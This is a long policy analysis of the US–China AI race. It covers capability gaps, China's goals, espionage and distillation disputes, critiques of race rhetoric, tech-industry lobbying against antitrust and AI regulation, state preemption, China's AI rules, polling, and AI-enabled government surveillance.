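Epoch AI combines models' scores on many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese developers take to match an American score. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, reached a similar result in April 2026, when it put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of only two months, and the choice of tests explains much of the difference. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 scored 96% or 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, so those problems were too easy to separate them. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs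 in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Unpublished tests are a better guide because developers can't train their models on the answers. CAISI isn't neutral, since NIST, its parent agency, describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and Epoch AI, which is outside government, reached nearly the same figure.

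The gap in hacking ability may be smaller. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute reports that the model performed about as well as American models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

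Other measures make the two countries look almost level. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the remaining difference as 2.7%, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. In March, the best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464, according to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026).

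These ratings work like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The percentage gap between the ratings means little, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it without changing how often each model wins.

Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, shows how far text rankings and cyber tests can diverge. It tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A week later, British and American testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 software-hacking tasks, K3 never ran code of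 its choice on a target, while the best American models did so in about 20. This gap would matter to someone defending a power grid, even if someone who wants help with an email might not notice it.

The best evidence puts Chinese developers months behind rather than years, though the gap may now be growing again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that it could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

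### What is China trying to build?

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan projected that the core AI industry would be worth one trillion yuan by then, and much more if related industries were included. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses even more on using AI, in fields from farming to public administration. It sets targets of more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no target for AGI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping had told the Politburo that China's AI development should be strongly oriented toward applications.

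Chinese developers are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said his company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap to superintelligence. The government's position is also ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to take *tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng* seriously, a term that can mean either AGI or just general-purpose AI.

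People who think Beijing mainly wants AI used widely in industry can point to China's lower spending as evidence. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American cloud companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with about $102 billion for China's main technology companies. But China can't spend money on chips it can't buy, so low spending is weak evidence of low ambition.

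Beijing's treatment of the chips it was able to buy is better evidence. It left 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong to protect its own chipmakers, which a government would hardly have done if it expected superintelligence within two years and thought the winner would dominate the world. This choice fits a long competition over industry and self-reliance much better than a sprint to AGI, though it doesn't rule out a secret programme or a change of mind after a frightening American breakthrough.

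*The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington national-security think tank CNAS, compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine and expects many overlapping races. On that view, China could lead in factory robots while the United States led in automated research, and neither lead would determine the other. The idea of a single race comes from the belief that superintelligence would decide everything else.

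### What the hawks can show

People who want a harder line on China, often called hawks, have good evidence of hostile conduct. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer who copied AI files into his notes, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In another case, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets.

Chinese companies have also taken a lot from American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three of them of distilling Claude through about 16 million exchanges. In September it described a campaign by Alibaba involving 151 million exchanges, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Heffernan reports that China's embassy called similar accusations against Moonshot "entirely unfounded". Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in accusing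 them, but it also has the records.

The most troubling evidence concerns repression in Xinjiang. Police software there, which did not need a frontier model, combined data from checkpoints, cameras and phones to flag people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app in 2019 and found that it treated even ordinary behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity, as suspicious. According to a leaked government bulletin, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", their name for the camps.

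More recent operations did use one. Frudd, writing in The Epoch Times, describes an Anthropic report from September 2026 on a China-linked group that used Claude to find Uyghurs in the Syrian army and try to recruit them as spies. Others used it to watch Tibetan Buddhists, Falun Gong practitioners and Catholic cardinals. The Epoch Times has a stake in the story because Falun Gong practitioners founded it and its sister outlet was among the targets.

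This record gives governments good reason to protect AI companies from spies, and anyone reason to fear a world in which the Chinese Communist Party controlled the most powerful AI. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* therefore goes too far in calling the China threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation".

But it doesn't show that going faster is the right defence. In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in the company's office. Jay Clayton, the US intelligence chief, said the case showed "why winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative". The suspect was a Saudi national. Even if he had been working for Beijing, going faster would only have given him more to record, while better security would have addressed the problem directly.

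### Talking about a race, running one and winning it

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh separate three sets of dangers in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it creates a climate of fear, makes open discussion of AI's purposes harder and may start a real race. An actual race tempts developers to cut corners on safety and raises the risk of conflict, whoever comes first. If one group wins, it could hold far too much power.

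"Racing to the Precipice", a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a mathematical model to show how the first two are connected. Each team in the model chooses how careful to be, and care slows it down. The first team to finish gets the prize, but the less careful it has been, the more likely a disaster is. The teams' "enmity" ranges from not caring who wins to considering a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. A team near the top of that range has little reason to be careful, so more enmity makes disaster more likely even if the technology stays the same. Information can also make disaster more likely, because a team that learns it is only slightly behind may take more risks to catch up. The model assumes that the first system decides the whole contest, which people who expect many races dispute.

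The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is an example of harmful talk about a race that the speakers had misjudged. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful and the United States was well ahead. Kennedy's government still pursued a build-up to 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent much of the decade catching up.

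In a 2025 paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of two superpowers racing to AGI is largely a Western construction. American companies, investors and policy analysts tell it most often, and he finds little evidence that China's leaders have made AGI a national goal on anything like the scale the story implies. He fears that the United States will act on the story and give China's leaders a reason to pursue AGI on that scale.

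His case is strong on government policy, as the AI Plus plan and the blocked chips suggest, but weaker on the laboratories, since Liang and Wu have openly said they want AGI or superintelligence. Chinese officials also didn't get the idea of an AI contest only from Americans in the 2020s, since the 2017 plan already called AI a new focus of international competition. The belief that this contest will end soon, with one permanent winner, seems to be mostly Western.

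### The racial history of the rhetoric

Kerry McInerney, another Cambridge researcher, argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) that critics of the arms-race story have paid too little attention to race. She claims that the story borrows from the "clash of civilizations", the idea that the West and the East are separate cultures bound to collide, which makes cooperation look naive. She also claims that it revives the "Yellow Peril", an old European and American fear that Asian people would overwhelm the West. She connects this with "techno-Orientalism", in which Westerners imagine Asian people as technologically advanced but machine-like.

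An essay for the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the technology industry, makes the same argument about the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The essay criticises the commissioners for treating civilisational conflict with China as both inevitable and just, though it grants that concern about Chinese surveillance is urgent.

Some public remarks fit McInerney's description closely. In 2019 Kiron Skinner, the State Department's head of policy planning, called the rivalry with China a fight with "a really different civilization" and said it was the first with a great power that was "not Caucasian". Common Dreams quotes the investor Peter Thiel describing China's technology sector as a "Borg-like thing", after the *Star Trek* villains who have no individual will. Other remarks are hostile without being racial, and resemble what Americans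 said about the Soviet Union. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, quotes Shyam Sankar, a senior executive at the defence contractor Palantir, telling investors that "we are at war with China".

McInerney's interpretive method can show that today's language resembles older racist language, but it can't measure how much that resemblance affects policy compared with what the Chinese government does. The treatment of researchers of Chinese origin shows the effects more directly.

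In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage. MIT Technology Review examined its 77 known cases in 2021 and found that almost 90% of the roughly 150 defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter had been convicted. Many of the cases against academics concerned undeclared links to Chinese institutions rather than stolen secrets. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding such links, but dropped the case a year later after an Energy Department official said he hadn't been required to disclose them. The department ended the programme in February 2022, and its officials acknowledged that the programme had created a perception of bias.

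Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 American academics of Chinese descent that winter and published the results in 2023. About 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them. These numbers are large, even though people with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer and the survey can't separate the effects of the prosecutions from those of the anti-Asian violence during the pandemic.

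An American government that shares the hawks' goal of staying ahead has good reason not to drive away people who would otherwise work for American laboratories. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and that more of them are now staying there to work. The Next Web cites Stanford's finding that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89%, though that figure covers people from every country and the fall has several possible causes.

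The Ding case doesn't change this. Google could look for employees who move secret files to private accounts, whatever their origin. Suspicion based on ancestry would put thousands of innocent people under scrutiny and miss spies like Klaus Fuchs, who was German.

### Can talk of a race create one?

Palladium argued in 2024 that Chinese leaders also hear American warnings about China. If they believe that whoever comes second will be permanently subject to the winner, they have reason to speed up or to stop the leader by force, possibly by moving against Taiwan. Some security analysts have a related worry. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argues that the "AI arms race" story gets the risks wrong and adds new ones, above all that countries will rush to deploy unsafe systems.

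China's responses over the past decade support part of this, as each side treated the other's plans as a reason for its own. China's 2017 plan followed a burst of American activity, including White House reports on AI in late 2016 and wins by Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, over leading players. American defence circles then used the Chinese plan as evidence of a threat. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an article sponsored by the contractor Booz Allen that compared the moment to the space race.

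The clearest Chinese countermeasures followed American actions. After the US chip controls of October 2022, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and in 2024 it set up a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. Rhodium Group, a research firm, calls the pattern a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, including around Taiwan.

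Chinese officials have mostly responded to American talk of a race with offers of cooperation. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan called "Winning the Race". Three days later Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned against letting AI become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, had said in Paris that February that worsening relations were hurting joint work on AI safety. China gives up little by making such statements, and they suit a country that is behind and wants access to chips. But they show that its leaders noticed the American framing and saw some advantage in presenting themselves as the alternative.

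On this record, the prophecy of a race has come partly true for chips, where each side's measures have given the other reasons to go further. It hasn't yet come true for superintelligence, because China has no known crash programme to build it. It is hard to separate the effects of talk of a race from the effects of policy, because people who believed in the race also designed the export controls.

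The race story also affects what Americans are willing to do themselves. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". On that view, any pause for safety would shrink the lead.

ChinaTalk's article disputes this because China's progress depends partly on copying American models. American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese developers make up roughly half of it through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. If American companies held each new model for an extra six months of testing, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer for a model to copy. The lead might barely change, and could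 even grow if American companies kept improving their models during the wait. If American companies cut the computing power they use, their lead would shrink but probably not disappear.

These estimates extrapolate from past trends, and nobody has much direct evidence of how far a Chinese model would fall behind without American ones to learn from. China could also get around a delay in release by stealing model weights. But Sacks's conclusion depends on China keeping the same pace whatever American developers do, and a country that learns so much from American models would probably slow down somewhat if American developers did.

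## How do technology firms use China against regulation and antitrust?

If every month of the American lead over China counts, as David Sacks argued, then any rule that delays a developer by a month helps China. American technology companies have used versions of this argument since at least 2018, first against proposals to break them up and later against rules for AI. They have a lot of money at stake, which is a good reason to check the argument but doesn't make it wrong.

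### The campaign against antitrust

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate after a data leak. A photographer captured his notes, which included a response in case a senator asked about breaking up Facebook. Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018) quotes the response as "U.S. tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." He also told the senators that Chinese internet companies were a "strategic and competitive threat". Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points* called his remarks surprising because he was known for courting the Chinese government, which blocked Facebook.

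In June 2021 a House committee approved six antitrust bills aimed at the largest technology companies. That September twelve former security officials, including the former defence secretary Leon Panetta, urged Congress to study the bills' effect on national security before going further. They warned that the bills would harm research, help foreign competitors and "potentially put sensitive U.S. data and IP in the hands of Beijing". The quotation comes from Project DISCO's *Former Intel, Defense Officials* (2021), a post on a technology trade association's blog. The officials also argued that Beijing supports "national champion" companies. But they didn't mention that China was cracking down on its own technology giants, as Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021) pointed out. Chinese regulators were then trying to break up the payments app Alipay.

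Several of the twelve had joined the boards of organisations that worked for or took money from companies such as Google and Amazon. One signatory, Frances Townsend, had helped lead the national-security board of the American Edge Project, a group that Facebook funded. Three other former officials, including Robert O'Brien, sent Congress a similar warning in 2022. They did not disclose that the trade association behind Project DISCO had paid O'Brien's consulting firm at least $1,012,500. Fang (2024) found this in tax records and reported it in *Intelligence Officials Secretly Paid by Big Tech to Fight Antitrust Reforms*. The officials may have believed what they told Congress, but its members would have wanted to know about the money.

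The American Edge Project worked on a larger scale, with $38 million from Facebook (now Meta) over two fiscal years, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, a critical watchdog's report, describes how the group recruited former politicians from both parties and gave grants to organisations that then promoted its message. At least half of its 24 member organisations had received money from American Edge or directly from Facebook. In a 2021 television advertisement, the group showed the flags of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia and asked whether America "or someone else" would lead the future.

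The argument did not convince everyone who was worried about China. In *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Ellis and Frederick (2022) called it self-serving. The civil-liberties group EFF called it spurious. By 2024, every major technology antitrust bill of the previous four years had failed in Congress. It is hard to know how much the China argument contributed, because the companies also lobbied on jobs and told Democrats that the bills would lead to more hate speech.

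### Does concentration weaken national security?

In *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech* (2020), the American law professor Ganesh Sitaraman argues that breaking up the large technology companies would strengthen national security, contrary to the companies' claim that it would weaken it. He starts with their ties to China. Apple made its phones there, Microsoft had built a version of Windows for the Chinese government, and Google had worked on a censored search engine. Since China expects private companies to share useful technology with its military, American investment there may have helped China compete with the United States.

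Those ties also give Beijing leverage over the companies and, through their lobbyists, over Washington. Sitaraman expects that in a market of many smaller companies, some would avoid China altogether and others would lobby against each other. He admits that, in theory, a monopolist might be rich enough to give up the Chinese market while small companies could not. In practice, he says, the giants were desperate to expand there.

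He also thinks protected companies innovate less. In the 1980s Japan supported its electronics giants while the United States pursued IBM, its dominant computer company, in a long antitrust case. The case left room for newcomers such as Microsoft and Apple. AT&T, the telephone monopoly, held back a recording device its laboratory had invented in the 1930s because managers feared people would use the telephone less.

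Concentration leaves the armed forces dependent on a few suppliers. Government auditors found in 2019 that 67% of 183 major weapons contracts had involved no competition. Sitaraman expects the same high prices and slow improvement as in weapons contracting if the Pentagon comes to rely on a few technology companies. Five advocacy groups led by the American Economic Liberties Project (2021) argued that monopolies also "pool risk", because a spy who gets into one dominant company can take a great deal.

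The companies' best reply is that their scale supports research. The five largest American technology companies spend more than $150 billion a year on research and development, more than any country except the United States and China, according to *Why Big Tech Matters for National Security* (2025) from ITIF, a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund. This doesn't show how much research would be lost in a break-up, and Sitaraman notes that Facebook would still have billions of users without Instagram. But scale matters more for frontier AI than it did for social media. OpenAI and Anthropic began as small companies, and both needed money and computing power from large technology companies to compete.

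Sitaraman's point about Chinese ties now fits Nvidia, which pressed for permission to sell to China, better than it fits OpenAI and Anthropic, since both restrict Chinese customers. His point about dependence applies more to AI developers, because a government that has built its systems around one company's model can't easily replace it. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) suggested a reasonable compromise of punishing companies that abuse their position while designing any break-up with national security in mind.

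### From antitrust to AI rules

In the first half of 2024 the American Edge Project spent at least $150,000 on Facebook advertisements against AI regulation. In one, the group called such rules "pro-China legislation", though the advertisements didn't name specific bills. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, told Transformer that it "matters greatly which country builds the future" and that losing America's technological edge would endanger the country's security and economy.

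The companies used similar language in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes their submissions at length. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI rules could undermine national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to preempt, or override, state rules on frontier models. Anthropic also wanted to preserve American dominance, but it asked federal agencies to become better at testing powerful AI systems. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, later opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Fear of China can therefore lead a company to ask for more government oversight as well as less.

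Supporters of that moratorium, which would have lasted ten years in the version the House passed, said the United States needed it to beat China. After the Senate voted it down, Republican leaders tried and failed to put a similar measure in the annual defence bill. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order describes a race with adversaries and says American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

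The industry was also preparing for the 2026 elections. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The fund first targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. He had sponsored a state bill that would require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The fund's leaders said that laws like his would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership". Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards.

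### Who can override a state law?

Because the president can't cancel a state law alone, Executive Order 14365 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened states that had "onerous" AI laws with the loss of some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sought comments on a statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's AI Act.

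Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has this power. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) notes that none of these federal measures is a statute.

They may still have had an effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, and in May the state replaced it before any court had ruled. The new version relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC says it drops "many important safety and testing requirements". But Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025, and Governor Jared Polis had doubts about it when he signed it, so federal pressure wasn't the only reason for the change.

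The debate over state AI rules moves to a new Congress in January 2027, with Democrats in control of the House. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still enforce their general laws, protect children and set rules for businesses that use AI.

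On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", a major change to the bill that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Companies complain that they can't follow fifty sets of rules. A federal floor would only partly solve that problem, while a single strict federal law would solve it completely. The complaint therefore supports having one national law but not a weak one, so companies need the claim about China to justify weak rules.

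### Abiri's three premises

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice". Governments give up safety rules now to gain speed, planning to "win first, tidy up later". Abiri argues that even if the countries are racing, the bargain would make the United States safer only if speed produced a lasting lead, rules slowed developers significantly, and getting ahead added more security than unregulated AI took away.

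He addresses the claim of a lasting lead by noting that the best American model's advantage on the Arena website fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He says AI methods spread quickly because the cost of reaching a given ability keeps falling, many developers publish their models, and researchers change jobs.

Those percentages are a poor measure of the gap, and Epoch AI's estimate of about seven months suggests that the American lead has persisted. Each model's advantage is brief, but American companies keep releasing better ones. They can fairly reply that they need to keep moving fast to stay ahead, but a modest rule would do limited damage. If a law added one month of testing before every release and Chinese developers didn't slow down, a seven-month lead would fall to six months and stay there. It would keep shrinking only if the law also slowed the research behind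 the next model.

Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow companies comes mostly from other industries. In Britain, financial start-ups that tested products under a regulator's supervision raised about 15% more money. The typical review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after the US Congress let the regulator charge companies fees and set deadlines. This shows that a regulator works faster when it is well funded, but not that companies would be slower without a review. A survey he cites on investors' wish for clear rules was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, not AI. He also acknowledges that bad rules can be expensive, citing an estimate that American banking reforms after the 2008 crisis added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

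Abiri argues that deregulation removes a defence against each of three security dangers. Fake images and voices that are cheap to make already help foreign propagandists, and the usual defences, such as labels that record where an image came from, need rules that make companies use them. Within a few years AI may help more people design biological weapons, and governments could respond by screening orders for synthetic DNA and checking models before release. Later, developers racing to build AI that surpasses people would be tempted to release systems they can't control.

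This is the strongest part of his case, though it works better for some rules than others. A law that makes DNA suppliers check their customers helps no matter which country's model a terrorist used, but a law on American models does nothing about a Chinese model that anyone can download. The companies could also argue that strict American rules would push users towards such models. That would be a real drawback, and a government should weigh it against the accidents and misuse the rules prevent.

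### Do rules slow frontier developers?

The companies have some good evidence from other technology rules. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that about a third left the market after Europe's privacy law took effect in 2018. The number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have misused people's data, but the effect is still large.

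It is less clear that frontier developers would suffer in the same way. Many of those apps came from tiny businesses, while the companies that train frontier models spend billions of dollars and already employ safety staff. California's 2025 frontier AI law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the leading companies were already publishing such plans. Nobody has shown that the law delayed the training of a frontier model, but it is new and fairly mild. Licensing or long mandatory tests could delay training much more.

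The clearest recent delays, to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, came from an export-control order and a government request. A company that wants to avoid delays has reason to prefer a published rule with a deadline over these interventions.

### China has binding AI rules

In January 2025 Sacks wrote that President Biden's AI order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and added "Obviously not." But China already had binding AI rules, some of them stricter than anything in the order.

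In March 2022 China began regulating the algorithms that recommend online content, and in January 2023 it added rules on artificial images, audio and video. The most important set, the Interim Measures for generative AI, took effect that August. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company generally has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. The chatbot's answers must respect "core socialist values". Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers test the model on at least 1,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

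These rules have slowed Chinese companies. Abiri cites a delay of roughly six months while regulators assessed Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the search company Baidu. The process then became quicker, and officials had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025.

China's rules also have limits that help the technology firms' case. Officials dropped a stricter licensing plan from the 2023 draft, and the final version applies only to services offered to the public. A Chinese company can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without passing the assessment. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Beijing is deliberately lenient and that this may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. Much of the testing covers political content and does little to stop a model from escaping control or helping someone build a weapon.

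Chinese AI companies face rules too, as American ones do. China might not match a strict American law on catastrophic risks. But its developers have stayed within months of American ones while seeking approval for their products under Chinese rules, which is evidence that not every delay is fatal.

### What do voters say about speed and safety?

Poll results on antitrust depend heavily on the question. In a 2021 Ipsos poll for the American Edge Project, 81% of voters said it was dangerous for the United States to fall behind other countries in technology. The group used its polls to argue that voters didn't want to break up technology companies, but people can want their country to lead and still support breakups. When Vox and Data for Progress asked about breakups directly the same year, 59% supported them, according to the Tech Transparency Project.

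In a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, most Republicans and most Democrats preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". The poll linked the careful approach to keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which probably made that option more attractive.

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America against its rivals, surveyed 3,128 adults. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The survey also found that 79% thought it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. The question about rules and speed did not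 mention China, so the results don't show whether a warning about China would have changed people's answers.

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans and told all of them that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some also read an argument for staying ahead, some read about the dangers of such a race, and some read an appeal to common humanity. People who read about the dangers agreed more with cooperating with China than with investing more in military AI. This suggests that how the race is described affects people's views, but the experiment covered military spending and cooperation, not rules for companies. To better test the effect on support for regulation, researchers could ask two randomly assigned groups about the same safety law and warn only one of them about China.

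The leaders of Leading the Future spoke about China when they announced their opposition to Bores. But when an affiliated group advertised against him to New York voters, it attacked his past work for Palantir, whose software immigration agents use. This is slight evidence that campaign professionals expected the Palantir attack to work better with these voters than talk of China.

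## Does a security framing widen state surveillance?

The advertisement against Alex Bores was based on the assumption that New Yorkers dislike software that helps immigration agents find people. Civil-liberties lawyers expect that treating AI as a security matter will spread this kind of surveillance power. They argue that language models let agencies learn far more from data they already hold or can buy, and that national-security exemptions free those agencies from most AI rules.

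### When reading took people

During the Vietnam War, the US Army spied on civil-rights organisations, anti-war demonstrators and women's groups at home. It used about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a July 2026 analysis by Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University. That is roughly 67 files per agent, a crude ratio that suggests why even an army could not keep a file on everyone.

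Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, told a House subcommittee on behalf of the digital-rights group EFF that Americans' privacy used to depend on the high cost of surveillance. Following one person took a lot of work, and nobody could find out later where that person had been the year before. Phones then made collection cheap, and data brokers (companies that gather and resell personal information) began selling the results, but someone still had to make sense of the data.

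Software did part of that work before language models existed. Palantir's tools, for example, link records across databases by matching names or telephone numbers. But much of what people reveal about themselves is in ordinary prose, which language models can read directly. In studies that Patel cites, AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and identified some interviewees from interviews with the identifying details removed. Other studies found that models could infer political views from text that did not state them.

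An analyst can therefore start with a trait and ask for everyone who has it. Patel imagines someone asking who in a data set holds "unAmerican" views, or who is likely to organise an anti-abortion rally. MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026) suggests that AI agents could give an unskilled worker the abilities of a team of trained analysts.

These studies show what the models can do, but not how often agencies use them this way on Americans. The agencies do have the tools, since the Pentagon announced deals in May 2026 to run eight companies' AI on its classified networks, but how they use them is mostly secret.

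### From a weather app to a profile

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires a warrant for a search. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court applied this requirement to a week of location records that the government had demanded from phone companies. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), it extended the reasoning to much shorter periods. The government argues that these rulings cover records it compels a company to produce, not records it buys.

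The Pentagon has bought a lot of commercial data. Patel lists press reports that US Special Operations Command paid for location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and that military branches bought access to an internet-traffic database that grows by 100 billion records a day. The Pentagon acknowledges buying commercial data but has not revealed how much.

Suppose a woman in Ohio installs a weather app and lets it use her location. The app sends her coordinates and a number that identifies her phone to an advertising company. A broker buys the records and sells them, with millions of others, to a military intelligence agency, which doesn't ask a judge for permission because it is buying the data.

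The records don't include her name, but her phone spends most nights at one address and most weekdays at a hospital. Public property records and the hospital's website are enough to identify her. The agency can now see that she goes to a mosque on Fridays and has attended two demonstrations outside an immigration office. A patient analyst could have worked all this out ten years ago.

A language model then reads public posts from the area and finds an anonymous account whose author mentions night shifts, the mosque and both demonstrations. It identifies the account as probably hers and writes a page on her religion, politics, friends and routine. It can do the same for everyone else in the data, although nobody suspects them of a crime.

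Such a profile can be wrong, and searching a whole population for a small number of people multiplies the errors. In an invented example, a model searches data on a million people for 1,000 who are planning violence. It flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. That makes 900 correct flags and about 20,000 wrong ones, so more than 95% of the people flagged were not planning violence. Analysts could check each name, but Patel points out that they may fear being blamed for ignoring a correct warning more than for acting on a false one. Someone wrongly flagged could then be put on a watchlist and find the listing nearly impossible to challenge.

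The rules on buying commercial data leave most decisions to the agencies. A 2024 policy framework calls for extra protection for "sensitive" commercial data, but doesn't explicitly include location data. Each agency decides whether a data set contains a "substantial" amount of Americans' personal information, or reveals enough of their activities to establish a "pattern of life". In 2024, the House voted 219 to 199 for a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never took it up.

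### Foreign intelligence that includes Americans

Patel's other analysis, *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026), is about data that agencies collect themselves. Some of it comes from bulk collection abroad under Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981. She discusses SOMALGET, under which the National Security Agency recorded nearly every mobile-phone call in the Bahamas. Americans who called someone there could be on the recordings.

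Agencies collect other data under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them require American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general rules each year but not the individual targets. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If an American writes to a target, the message goes into a database that the FBI can search without a warrant.

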